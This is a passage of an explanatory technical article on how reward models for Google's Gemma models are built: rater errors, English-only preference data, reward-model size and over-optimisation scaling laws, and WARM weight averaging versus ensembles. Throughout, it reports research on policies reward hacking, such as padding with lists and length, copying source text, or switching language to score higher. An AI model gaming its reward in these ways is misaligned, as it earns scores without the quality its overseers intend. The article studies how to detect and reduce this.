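More data reduce the errors caused by raters who guess, but compound the errors caused by raters who judge by appearance. Suppose 75% of raters don't check the answers. If those raters guess, the chance that a majority favours the wrong answer falls from about 26% with 11 raters to about 3% with 101. If they go by appearance, it rises from about 70% to 94%.

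Random errors can still do harm in a large dataset by shrinking the gaps between reward scores. At β = 1, a lead of 2 in reward score multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 7.4 during reinforcement learning, while a lead of 0.4 multiplies them by only 1.5. The developer could compensate with a smaller β if every gap shrank by the same proportion, but raters are more likely to guess about drug doses than about whether a paragraph is easy to read. The gaps for accuracy would then shrink more than the gaps for style, and training would put relatively more weight on style.

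### Missing expertise and changing instructions

A rater without medical training may get the lisinopril comparison wrong even with an hour to work on it. Under the old GlobalLogic rule, that rater would skip it. Skipping avoids a bad label, but unless a qualified person takes over, the reward model gets no label for that comparison and has to extrapolate from other subjects.

Under the new rule, the effect depends on how the developer uses the rater's note. A developer could use the rating to train a score for presentation but not one for factuality, which would suit the multi-headed reward model that Google described in December 2023. If the developer ignores the note and treats the rating as an overall preference, the response with the neat table gets credit for medical accuracy that nobody assessed.

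Changes in instructions can cause errors even when every rater does the job perfectly. Suppose half the comparisons come from a period when the instructions put accuracy first, and 88% of raters chose A. The other half come from a period when raters judged presentation, and 27% chose A. Together, they give A about 57% of the choices and a lead of 0.3. The reward model treats this as a question on which people disagree, although each group was fairly consistent. Recording which instructions applied to each comparison would let the developer separate the two groups.

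Developers often check quality by measuring how often raters agree, but this can miss systematic errors. If all raters follow an instruction to treat wrong dates as minor, or all trust the same neat table, they will agree often. To find the error, the developer needs someone with the relevant knowledge and enough time to re-rate a sample of the answers.

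## Gemma 1 and 2: English preference data and a reward model larger than the policy

Google's reports on Gemma 1 and 2 give two details about reward modelling that Google left out for Gemini 1.0. Both reports state the language of the preference data, and the Gemma 2 report gives a rough size for the reward model.

### English comparisons and borrowed prompts

*Gemma* reports that Google trained the first models' Bradley-Terry reward model on English-only human comparisons. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning were also in English, as was most of the pretraining text. Google says it didn't train these models for state-of-the-art performance on multilingual tasks. The paper doesn't give the number of comparisons or the size of the reward model.

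Google again used English-only preference data for the next generation, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). These models have roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Google's *Model Page* for Gemma lists them as available in English.

Google built the post-training data for Gemma 2 by adding internal and public material to the data for Gemma 1.1, an update of the first models. The only public source it names is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots. Google used only the prompts from this collection.

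Google doesn't explain why it didn't use the answers. One likely reason is that other developers' chatbots wrote many of them, and a model trained to reproduce them could pick up their mistakes or introduce itself by another chatbot's name. Google did filter its synthetic data for what it calls mistaken self-identification. It also had little need for the answers, because a larger teacher model wrote most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the policy writes its own during reinforcement learning.

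Google used the same prompts for both phases, so real people's chatbot requests probably shaped the reinforcement learning as well. Google doesn't say whether raters ever compared answers to these prompts.

### What English labels mean for other languages

A reward model trained on English comparisons may still be useful in Turkish. It starts as a language model, and if that model learned some Turkish from general text, it may reward the same qualities in Turkish answers that were preferred in English ones.

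In *Reuse Your Rewards*, a study with several Google DeepMind co-authors, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this directly by training a reward model on human judgements in one language and using it to improve a policy that answered in another. The experiments covered summaries in six languages and open-ended chat in three. Judges compared the resulting policy's answers with those it gave after supervised fine-tuning alone, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

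In the best cases, human judges preferred the improved policy more than 70% of the time. The judges checked only some language pairs, with 100 or 250 examples for each, so Wu and colleagues used a large language model as the judge for wider coverage. For summarization, best-of-N sampling with a foreign-language reward model won 58.8% of the time on average across all 30 pairs of different languages. Training a new reward model on machine-translated preference data did slightly worse, at 57.5%. English was often among the best source languages.

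More surprisingly, a foreign-language reward model sometimes worked better than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up accidental word patterns. If an English reward model overvalues the word "comprehensive", for instance, an English policy can exploit this by using the word everywhere, but a Spanish policy can't. They found that word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in others. This difference is consistent with their explanation but too small to confirm it.

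These results are encouraging for Gemma, but Google's conditions were harder. Wu and colleagues started from multilingual models, whereas Google trained Gemma mainly on English. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy on example answers in the target language, while Gemma's examples were all in English. When they replaced those examples with machine translations, the fine-tuned model became substantially worse. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost quality, except in some runs that broke down.

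OpenAI had seen a milder version of this transfer with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though its data were over 96% English.

Transfer seems to be weakest for languages with little text available, where it would be most useful. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in one language carries over to others, but such languages, including Swahili and Telugu, benefited less from training in other languages and more from data of their own. English was often not the best source. For two of the Qwen models in the study, training in Bengali helped Chinese the most. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because the study varied the language in which the policy trained, not the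 language of human preference labels.

A reward model can also rank answers correctly in every language while scoring the languages on different scales. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four of the evaluators were reward models, including one built by outside developers on Gemma 2 27B. On average, these reward models gave higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web, and the lowest scores to answers in English.

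One test item paired the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" with a poor answer that accepted the premise. A reward model built on Llama scored this answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked a better answer higher in both languages. Reward models are usually tested by counting how many pairs they rank correctly, which can't detect this difference in scores between languages.

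Such a shift does no harm if all the candidate answers to a prompt are in Ukrainian, since only the differences between their scores matter. But a policy that can choose its language could get a higher score by switching, which Zhou and colleagues mention as a possible form of reward hacking. English-only comparisons can't correct this, because raters never compare an English answer with a Ukrainian one. How much a policy could gain is uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues translated each prompt together with its answer and so didn't measure the effect of switching only the answer's language.

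Keeping only the answers that score above a fixed threshold can favor one language over another, even if the policy doesn't switch languages. With one such threshold on safety questions, the Llama-based reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

Developers can also train on several languages from the start. *mR3* (Anugraha et al., 2025) describes an evaluator trained on 72 languages. It beat much larger models, including GPT-OSS-120B, on multilingual benchmarks for reward models while being up to nine times smaller, so broad language coverage can make up for a good deal of size. The coverage also seems to help with languages outside the training data, since human annotators preferred the evaluator's reasoning even in some of those.

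*CroCo* (2026) tries preference pairs in which the better and worse answers are in different languages. Such pairs could help put answers in different languages on one scale. They also require a choice that doesn't arise with English-only data: whether the prompt should match the language of the better answer or the worse one. In Italian, matching the worse answer gave the larger gain, but the paper attributes this to a small number of tests and high variance.

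Google reports no test of Gemma 2's reward model in any language other than English.

### A reward model ten times the size

For Gemma 2, Google replaced Gemma 1.1's reward model with one that is "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and oriented more towards conversation, specifically multi-turn conversation. Such a reward model has to give a lower score to, for example, a sixth reply that suggests a hotel above the budget the user gave in the first message. Google doesn't explain how it made the reward model more conversational, though one way would be to add more comparisons with long histories. Raters later judged Gemma 2's long conversations to be better than Gemma 1.1's, but Google had also changed the initial training and the example answers, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward model alone.

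An order of magnitude usually means a factor of about ten. The three Gemma 2 models have 2.6, 9.2 and 27.2 billion total parameters, so reward models ten times as large would have about 26, 92 and 272 billion. Google doesn't say whether it trained a separate reward model for each policy or used one for all three.

OpenAI had done the opposite with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for a policy with 175 billion parameters, which saved a lot of computation. They also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. That made it less suitable as a starting point for the value function, a network that estimates expected reward during reinforcement learning.

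Their small reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the group of labellers it had learned from. Two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a larger reward model might still have done better, because a model can predict labellers' choices more often than two labellers agree. For example, if every comparison split the labellers 84 to 16, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, while a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

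Google doesn't explain why it used a reward model larger than the policy. *Gemma 2* includes several ablations, which are experiments that change one design decision at a time. They cover distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), the attention mechanism, network depth and prompt format. None varies the size of the reward model, so evidence that a larger one helps has to come from elsewhere.

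### How size affects over-optimisation

Most of that evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.

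Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy's score kept climbing.

Two formulas fit the results. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and R is the gain in gold score:

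Best-of-N sampling: R = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

The constant a determines the early improvement, and b determines how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, this is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d.

In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while b became smaller as the reward model grew. The next table shows the effect of a smaller b, using invented values and a = 1.

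| b | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain at a KL of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Reducing b by a fifth raises the best achievable gain by about a third and lets the policy move almost three times as far in KL before its answers start to get worse. This margin would help a developer who doesn't know exactly where the peak is, because a run that goes too far would do less damage.

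The KL penalty didn't offer the same protection. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. They caution that this result could depend on the learning algorithm's settings.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after looking at values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It can't hold for very small changes to the policy, because its slope at zero is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic curve in d fit about as well in those experiments.

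Gao and colleagues suggest why a larger reward model has a smaller *b*. Some of a reward model's error is random noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only about half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, but true quality still rises. This noise therefore lowers *a* but can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, such as ones so long that extra length no longer helps. The later paper on direct alignment reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length when they extrapolate. A larger model may be able to learn that length helps only when it adds information.

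These experiments also cast doubt on whether the ratio in Google's description matters. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a 27-billion-parameter policy would over-optimise a 26-billion-parameter reward model about as much as a 2.6-billion-parameter policy would. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and their largest proxy reward model was only two and a half times the size of the main policy.

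The biggest limitation is that the gold reward model replaced human raters. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A larger reward model should predict raters' choices better, including mistaken ones, such as preferring a neat table that contains a wrong drug dose.

### More parameters or more comparisons

Google could also have tried to improve the reward model by collecting more comparisons. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

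The returns then diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If we ignore constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12%.

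Their theory also says how far a policy should move from the reference model. The gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, a larger K brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons should therefore raise the KL limit by only a modest, fixed amount.

This may help explain Google's decision. Collecting ten times as many comparisons takes ten times as much of the raters' time, while a larger reward model mostly takes more computation. But the theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. It therefore doesn't cover methods like the one Asghari and colleagues tested, which chose informative pairs during training.

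Gao and colleagues also estimate the value of fresh comparisons. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new data before each one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gold score ends up higher by

b · d · log k

A larger reward model has a smaller b, so at the same distance it gains less from each update. A developer can therefore partly replace frequent new ratings with a larger reward model.

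### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A larger reward model may rank answers more accurately, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee efficient training. Accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that a reward model puts in the right order, however small the gap between their scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of that gap.

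Suppose a policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second pushes the policy towards the better answer ten times as hard.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers and their mean. It is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.01 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

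(reward variance)^(−1/3)

With everything else equal, a hundredfold drop in variance raises this minimum time by a factor of 4.6.

In this example, the developer could just multiply the first model's scores by ten. Rescaling over a general set of answers helps less if the reward model uses most of its range on differences that never occur among the policy's answers. For example, a reward model might score gibberish near 0 and every fluent answer close to 1. A policy that always writes fluently would learn very little from it, while a weaker policy that still produces some gibberish would improve quickly.

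The best reward model therefore depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, and their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. They also found that training on a proxy could give better results than training on the true reward if the proxy separated the policy's answers more clearly.

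This matters for Gemma 2 because the largest of its three policies is ten times the size of the smallest. A reward model may separate the largest policy's answers well and the smallest policy's poorly, or the reverse. Google has not published its reward model's accuracy or the spread of its scores.

### What the extra size costs

A rough calculation shows how much computation a large reward model requires. It assumes a policy with 2.6 billion parameters, a reward model with 26 billion and an answer of 1,000 tokens. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because it also involves computing how to change each parameter.

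Generating the answer then takes about 5.2 trillion operations and training the policy on it takes another 15.6 trillion, for a total of roughly 21 trillion (2.1 × 10^13). Scoring the answer takes 52 trillion (5.2 × 10^13). The table compares this with a reward model the same size as the policy and with the sizes OpenAI used for its largest InstructGPT model.

| Policy | Reward model | Generating and training | Scoring | Scoring as share of total |
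|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 21 trillion | 5.2 trillion | 20% |
| 2.6 billion | 26 billion | 21 trillion | 52 trillion | 71% |
| 175 billion | 6 billion | 1,400 trillion | 12 trillion | 1% |

The calculation leaves out the reference model, any value function and the training of the reward model. It also overstates the delay from scoring, because the reward model can process the finished answer all at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently than the policy's token-by-token generation.

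When the reward model is ten times the size of the policy, scoring takes more operations than any other part of the training step, and the whole step takes almost three times as many operations as with a reward model the same size as the policy. This can still be worthwhile for a small model, because Google does the scoring only during training, and people who download Gemma 2 run just the policy. If Google had relied on best-of-N sampling instead, every user would need the large reward model as well.

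## Gemma 3: averaging reward models against reward hacking

Google trained Gemma 3 using reward models made by averaging the parameters of several others. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions these models in one sentence, which says they were "trained with human feedback data". The same sentence lists two rewards that don't depend on raters, one from running code and one from known answers to maths problems.

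Google cites a method called WARM and says it used an "improved" version, but doesn't describe the improvements or give the number or size of the reward models. Multilingual ability was one of the training goals, but Google doesn't say which languages the human feedback covered.

The method comes from *WARM*, which Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted in January 2024. They wanted to address two causes of reward hacking: the policy drifts away from the kinds of answer in the preference data, and the labels are inconsistent, partly because raters fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness.

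### From several reward models to one

WARM has three steps:

1. Build a reward model from a fine-tuned language model in the usual way. Train only the added scoring layer at first, since a layer with random parameters could distort what the rest of the model has already learned.
2. Make M copies and fine-tune each one on the same preference data. Each copy sees the comparisons in a different order and has slightly different settings, such as the learning rate.
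3. Average the copies parameter by parameter. If one parameter is 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 in three copies, it becomes 0.33 in the final reward model.

In a variation called Baklava, the reward models start from different snapshots of the same supervised fine-tuning run. This makes them more diverse without extra computation.

The older alternative is a prediction ensemble, which keeps all M reward models and averages their scores. If φ₁ to φ_M are the parameters of the M models, the two methods score an answer y to a prompt x as follows:

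Prediction ensemble: [r(x, y; φ₁) + … + r(x, y; φ_M)] / M

Weight-averaged reward model: r(x, y; (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M)

Both methods require M rounds of fine-tuning, but an ensemble needs more compute and memory during reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, with a policy of 2.6 billion parameters and a reward model of 26 billion, scoring an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 52 trillion operations with one reward model and 312 trillion with six. The whole training step grows from about 73 trillion operations to 333 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, six reward models also need 312 gigabytes of memory instead of 52. A weight-averaged reward model needs only as much compute and memory as a single one, however many models were averaged.

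A prediction ensemble can take less compute if its members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with one shared body and three small output layers. At 1.3 billion parameters, it did about as well as three separate reward models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But its members can differ only in their output layers. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers found that ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small set of adjustments throughout the model.

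### Why the copies need a common start

For a reward model that adds up weighted features, averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the scores. Language models are more complicated, and averaging the parameters of two good models can produce a useless one.

For example, a network with two parameters, a and b, might score an input x as a · b · x. With a = 2 and b = 3, it gives an input of 1 a score of 6. With a = 3 and b = 2, the score is also 6. Averaging these two networks gives a = 2.5 and b = 2.5, for a score of 6.25, close to the original 6. But a network with a = −2 and b = −3 also gives a score of 6. Averaging it with the first network makes both parameters zero, so the resulting network scores every input 0.

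Large networks have a huge number of equivalent arrangements because their internal units can be reordered without changing the output. Two models trained separately from scratch will probably have different arrangements. Copies of one pretrained model start with the same arrangement, and fine-tuning usually changes it too little to interfere with averaging.

Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. When two models have it, averaging their parameters with any weights produces a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies with the same weights. For example, if two reward models rank 76% and 74% of pairs correctly, their equal average should rank at least 75% correctly. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this by moving gradually from one reward model's parameters to another's and measuring accuracy at each step. The gains were small, with all accuracies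 on new summaries between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%.

The copies also have to differ, since averaging identical models changes nothing. A developer therefore wants fine-tuning runs that vary as much as possible without losing the common arrangement.

### What averaging removes

Suppose six reward models compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer should score 1 point higher, and all six models have learned a useful feature that captures this. Each model's estimate of the gap also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging the six scores divides that standard deviation by the square root of six, reducing it to about 0.41. The chance of ranking the incorrect answer higher falls from 16% to 0.7%.

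Now suppose the incorrect answer has a neat table, and all six models have learned to add 1.5 points for tables. Averaging still cuts the random error to 0.41, but the extra 1.5 points remain, so the incorrect answer leads by 0.5 points on average.

| | One model | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the random error | 1 | 0.41 |
| Bias shared by all six models | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong ranking without the shared bias | 16% | 0.7% |
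| Wrong ranking with the shared bias | 69% | 89% |

If the reward models share a bias strong enough to reverse the order of two responses, averaging their scores makes a wrong ranking more likely. A single model sometimes ranks the two correctly because its random error happens to cancel the bias, but averaging removes most of that random error.

Random errors matter more during optimisation than in a single comparison, because optimisation selects answers with high scores. Suppose a reward model scores 16 equally good answers, again with a random error of standard deviation 1 on each. The highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Averaging the scores of six such models reduces this to about 0.7.

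Errors can also be partly shared. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ and each has a variance of 1, the variance of their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging six models lowers the standard deviation to 0.76, and no number of models can lower it below 0.71. In that case, the developer gains more from making the models less alike than from adding more.

These formulas describe averaged scores. They should also hold approximately for averaged weights, because a model's score changes almost linearly when its parameters change by a small amount. In tests by Ramé and colleagues, averaging weights and averaging scores gave very similar accuracy.

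Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the models' parameters also helps when some labels are wrong. In their simplified theory, a feature of an answer affects the score only if the body of the model detects it and the final layer gives it some weight. If only one run in six learned a feature, averaging the parameters reduces both detection and weight to a sixth, so the feature keeps one thirty-sixth of its effect, compared with a sixth if the scores were averaged instead.

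| Runs that learned the feature | Effect with averaged scores | Effect with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Averaging helps against random labelling mistakes, because each run memorises different ones, but it doesn't remove a preference for tables that all six runs have learned. It would also suppress a useful feature that only one run learned, such as detecting when an answer gives an adult's dose for a child. The theory assumes that features are independent and that each run either learns a feature completely or misses it, so the exact numbers won't apply to a real language model.

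### The WARM experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on Reddit post summaries written by variants of OpenAI's GPT-3. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, wrote out its reasoning and then labelled the better summary in each pair. The researchers say such labels perform similarly to human ones, but their experiments don't directly show how WARM handles human raters' mistakes.

One test compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging their scores, after 25% of the training labels had been swapped. On the comparisons with swapped labels, the models agreed with the wrong label about 45% to 49% of the time. A reward model unaffected by the swapped labels would have agreed with only about 23% of them, since these models ranked about 77% of ordinary validation pairs correctly. The models had therefore memorised many wrong labels. Averaging weights reduced this memorisation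 more than averaging scores did, but much of it remained.

Averaging weights also did better on summaries from new sources. Ramé and colleagues call it "far better", which seems too strong because the accuracies in that test all lay between about 70.8% and 71.6%.

The differences were larger when the researchers used the reward models for reinforcement learning. They tracked the quality of the policy's summaries with a separate, larger reward model with different initial training. This model's scores rose at first and later collapsed, the usual pattern of reward hacking. With WARM, the scores peaked higher and collapsed later. The policy could also move further from the reference model before its summaries got worse, so the best KL penalty was smaller than with a single reward model.

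PaLM-L also judged the summaries. It preferred those from a policy trained for 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models to those of the original fine-tuned model 99.8% of the time. The same policy had a 79.4% win rate against one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but didn't improve the best result. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four additional models were individually less accurate.

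These win rates measure PaLM-L's preferences rather than people's, and PaLM-L had also produced the training labels. If its labels favored long summaries too much, the reward models could learn the same bias, and PaLM-L would then rate the resulting longer summaries more highly. The larger reward model is a partial check on this.

The comparison with prediction ensembles is also limited. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with an ensemble of only two models. WARM did better even when it averaged only two models, but they didn't test whether an average of six beats an ensemble of six. They also report that WARM improved best-of-N sampling.

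### Errors that all the models share

Other Google researchers had already studied the limits of ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). They started with five language models of the same size that differed only in the random seed for pretraining, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models. They repeated this for three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, writing factually consistent news summaries, and acting as a helpful assistant.

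On ordinary test data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. At the largest size, they ranked 71.4% of the Reddit summaries correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when reward models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. The preference data did not determine how to score many of the answers that optimisation selects.

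Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. Each member of a pretrain ensemble came from a different pretraining run, while the members of a finetune ensemble all came from the same one. The table gives results for best-of-N sampling with Reddit summaries and the largest reward models. An even larger reward model judged the selected summaries against those of the original fine-tuned policy.

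| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

The pretrain ensemble gained 4.7 percentage points over a single model, more than twice the finetune ensemble's gain. Models that start from the same model evidently make many of the same errors. This is a problem for WARM because the models it averages must share a starting point, like those in a finetune ensemble. Averaging the parameters of the pretrain ensemble's more diverse models would fail for the same reason as in the tiny network above.

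Even pretrain ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds that survived in them:

- The assistant wrote lists in about half its answers, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- They also copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

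The lists are surprising because they were about equally common in the preferred and rejected answers, so the labels gave no obvious reason to reward them. Yet the ensemble and three of its five members led the assistant to use lists in roughly half its answers. The shorter news summaries are easier to explain, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close comparisons of familiar answers. The models show little disagreement when the policy produces answers far from anything in the training data, because they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

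The amount of reward hacking measured depended on the judge. Evaluations by PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, showed more hacking in the policies after reinforcement learning than evaluations by the larger reward model. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the ensemble members, so it probably shared some of their errors.

### Using disagreement as a warning

A prediction ensemble produces several scores for each answer, which a developer can combine in different ways. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares averaging the scores with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts from the average a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores.

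The next example uses invented scores from five reward models. Four of them score answer B slightly lower than answer A, but the fifth overrates B.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

B has the higher average score, but A scores higher under both cautious rules. If all five models overrated B by the same amount, neither cautious rule would correct the error.

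Coste and colleagues adapted an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a larger "gold" reward model replaces human raters. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on its judgements, and in some tests they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. For best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, optimising the average score still eventually lowered the gold score. Neither cautious rule caused this decline, even with 12,500 samples per prompt.

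In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models or more training data.

These results are more optimistic than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, probably in large part because the experiments were designed differently. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which mostly produces the kind of error that averaging or a cautious rule can reduce. Their main tests also used reward models with only 44 million parameters, whose scores may vary more from run to run. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their tasks. They found little difference between the rules overall, though the cautious ones did slightly better in some tests with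 smaller models.

### Later evidence

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with a more varied group of evaluators. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved maths problems, and four language models judged whether each solution was right: the Qwen model itself and one each from Meta, Hugging Face, and Mistral and NVIDIA jointly. The reward was the average log probability they assigned to "Yes".

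Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, while the average reward kept rising. Using evaluators initially trained at four different organisations was therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking. Unlike in RLHF, however, the evaluators had not learned from human comparisons, and one of them was the model in training, which could start to score its own mistakes more highly.

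*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain both why averaging reward models works and why it fails. It proves that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one on the reference model's answers, improvements in the learned reward carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly averaging helps as a developer adds reward models from different training runs. More runs bring the average closer to what a typical run would learn, so if a typical run overrates lists, the average will too.

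Shared errors can also make disagreement among reward models a poor guide to which answers need a rater's attention. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label and did no better than with random choices. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving attributed this result to the members' shared pretrained model. Dwaracherla and colleagues later had more success using uncertainty estimates to look for the best answers.

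### How much of this applies to Gemma 3

Averaging reward models' weights, as WARM does, probably reduces random errors much as averaging their predictions does. The copies in WARM start from the same model and stay close to one another, and the two methods ranked answers with similar accuracy. WARM may even do better when different runs have memorised different labelling mistakes.

The weaknesses should carry over to WARM too. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test averaged weights, so there is no direct evidence that WARM would produce the same excess of lists. But nothing in the method removes a preference that every copy has learned. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM probably will too.

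The cautious rules can't be applied directly to a weight-averaged model, because it gives only one score. A score of 1.4 doesn't show whether the individual models would have agreed. In the simplified theory, averaging weights can still provide some of the same protection. If the fifth model overrates answer B by 4.5 points because of a feature that the other four missed, averaging leaves only one twenty-fifth of that error. B then scores about 0.7, which is lower than A's score. This protection depends on few of the models having learned the feature, and the theory may not describe a large reward model well.

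Google could recover some of the missing diversity by averaging both weights and scores. For example, a developer with the 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues could average the weights within each group of five that share a starting model, then average the scores of the five resulting models. Running those five would take a fifth of the computation of running all 25. Google doesn't say whether it tried anything similar for Gemma 3, and it reports no comparison between weight-averaged and single reward models.

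Rushed ratings are harder to correct by averaging, because all the copies of the reward model learn from the same human choices, even if their learning rates or data order differ. The same would apply to gaps left by English-only comparisons, if Google used those again.

Ramé and colleagues suggest an extension that could help, in which the averaged reward models are trained on different datasets, for example from different groups of labellers. If one group checks drug doses and another judges mainly by appearance, only some of the reward models will learn to overrate neat tables, and averaging will weaken that preference. They also suggest weighting the models unequally, which would let a developer give the more careful group more influence. Google's "improved" version might include such changes, but nothing in its report indicates this. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists six of WARM's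 seven authors as core contributors.

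## How Gemma is trained against the reward

A reward model only scores answers, so Google also needs an algorithm that changes the policy in response to the scores. For the first Gemma models, it used a variant of REINFORCE, a method from 1992. For Gemma 1.1, it switched to its own method, BOND, and for Gemma 3, it used improved versions of BOND and a companion method, WARP. Google's Gemma 3 report doesn't describe the improvements, but the papers on BOND and WARP explain the original methods.

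### REINFORCE with a fixed reference

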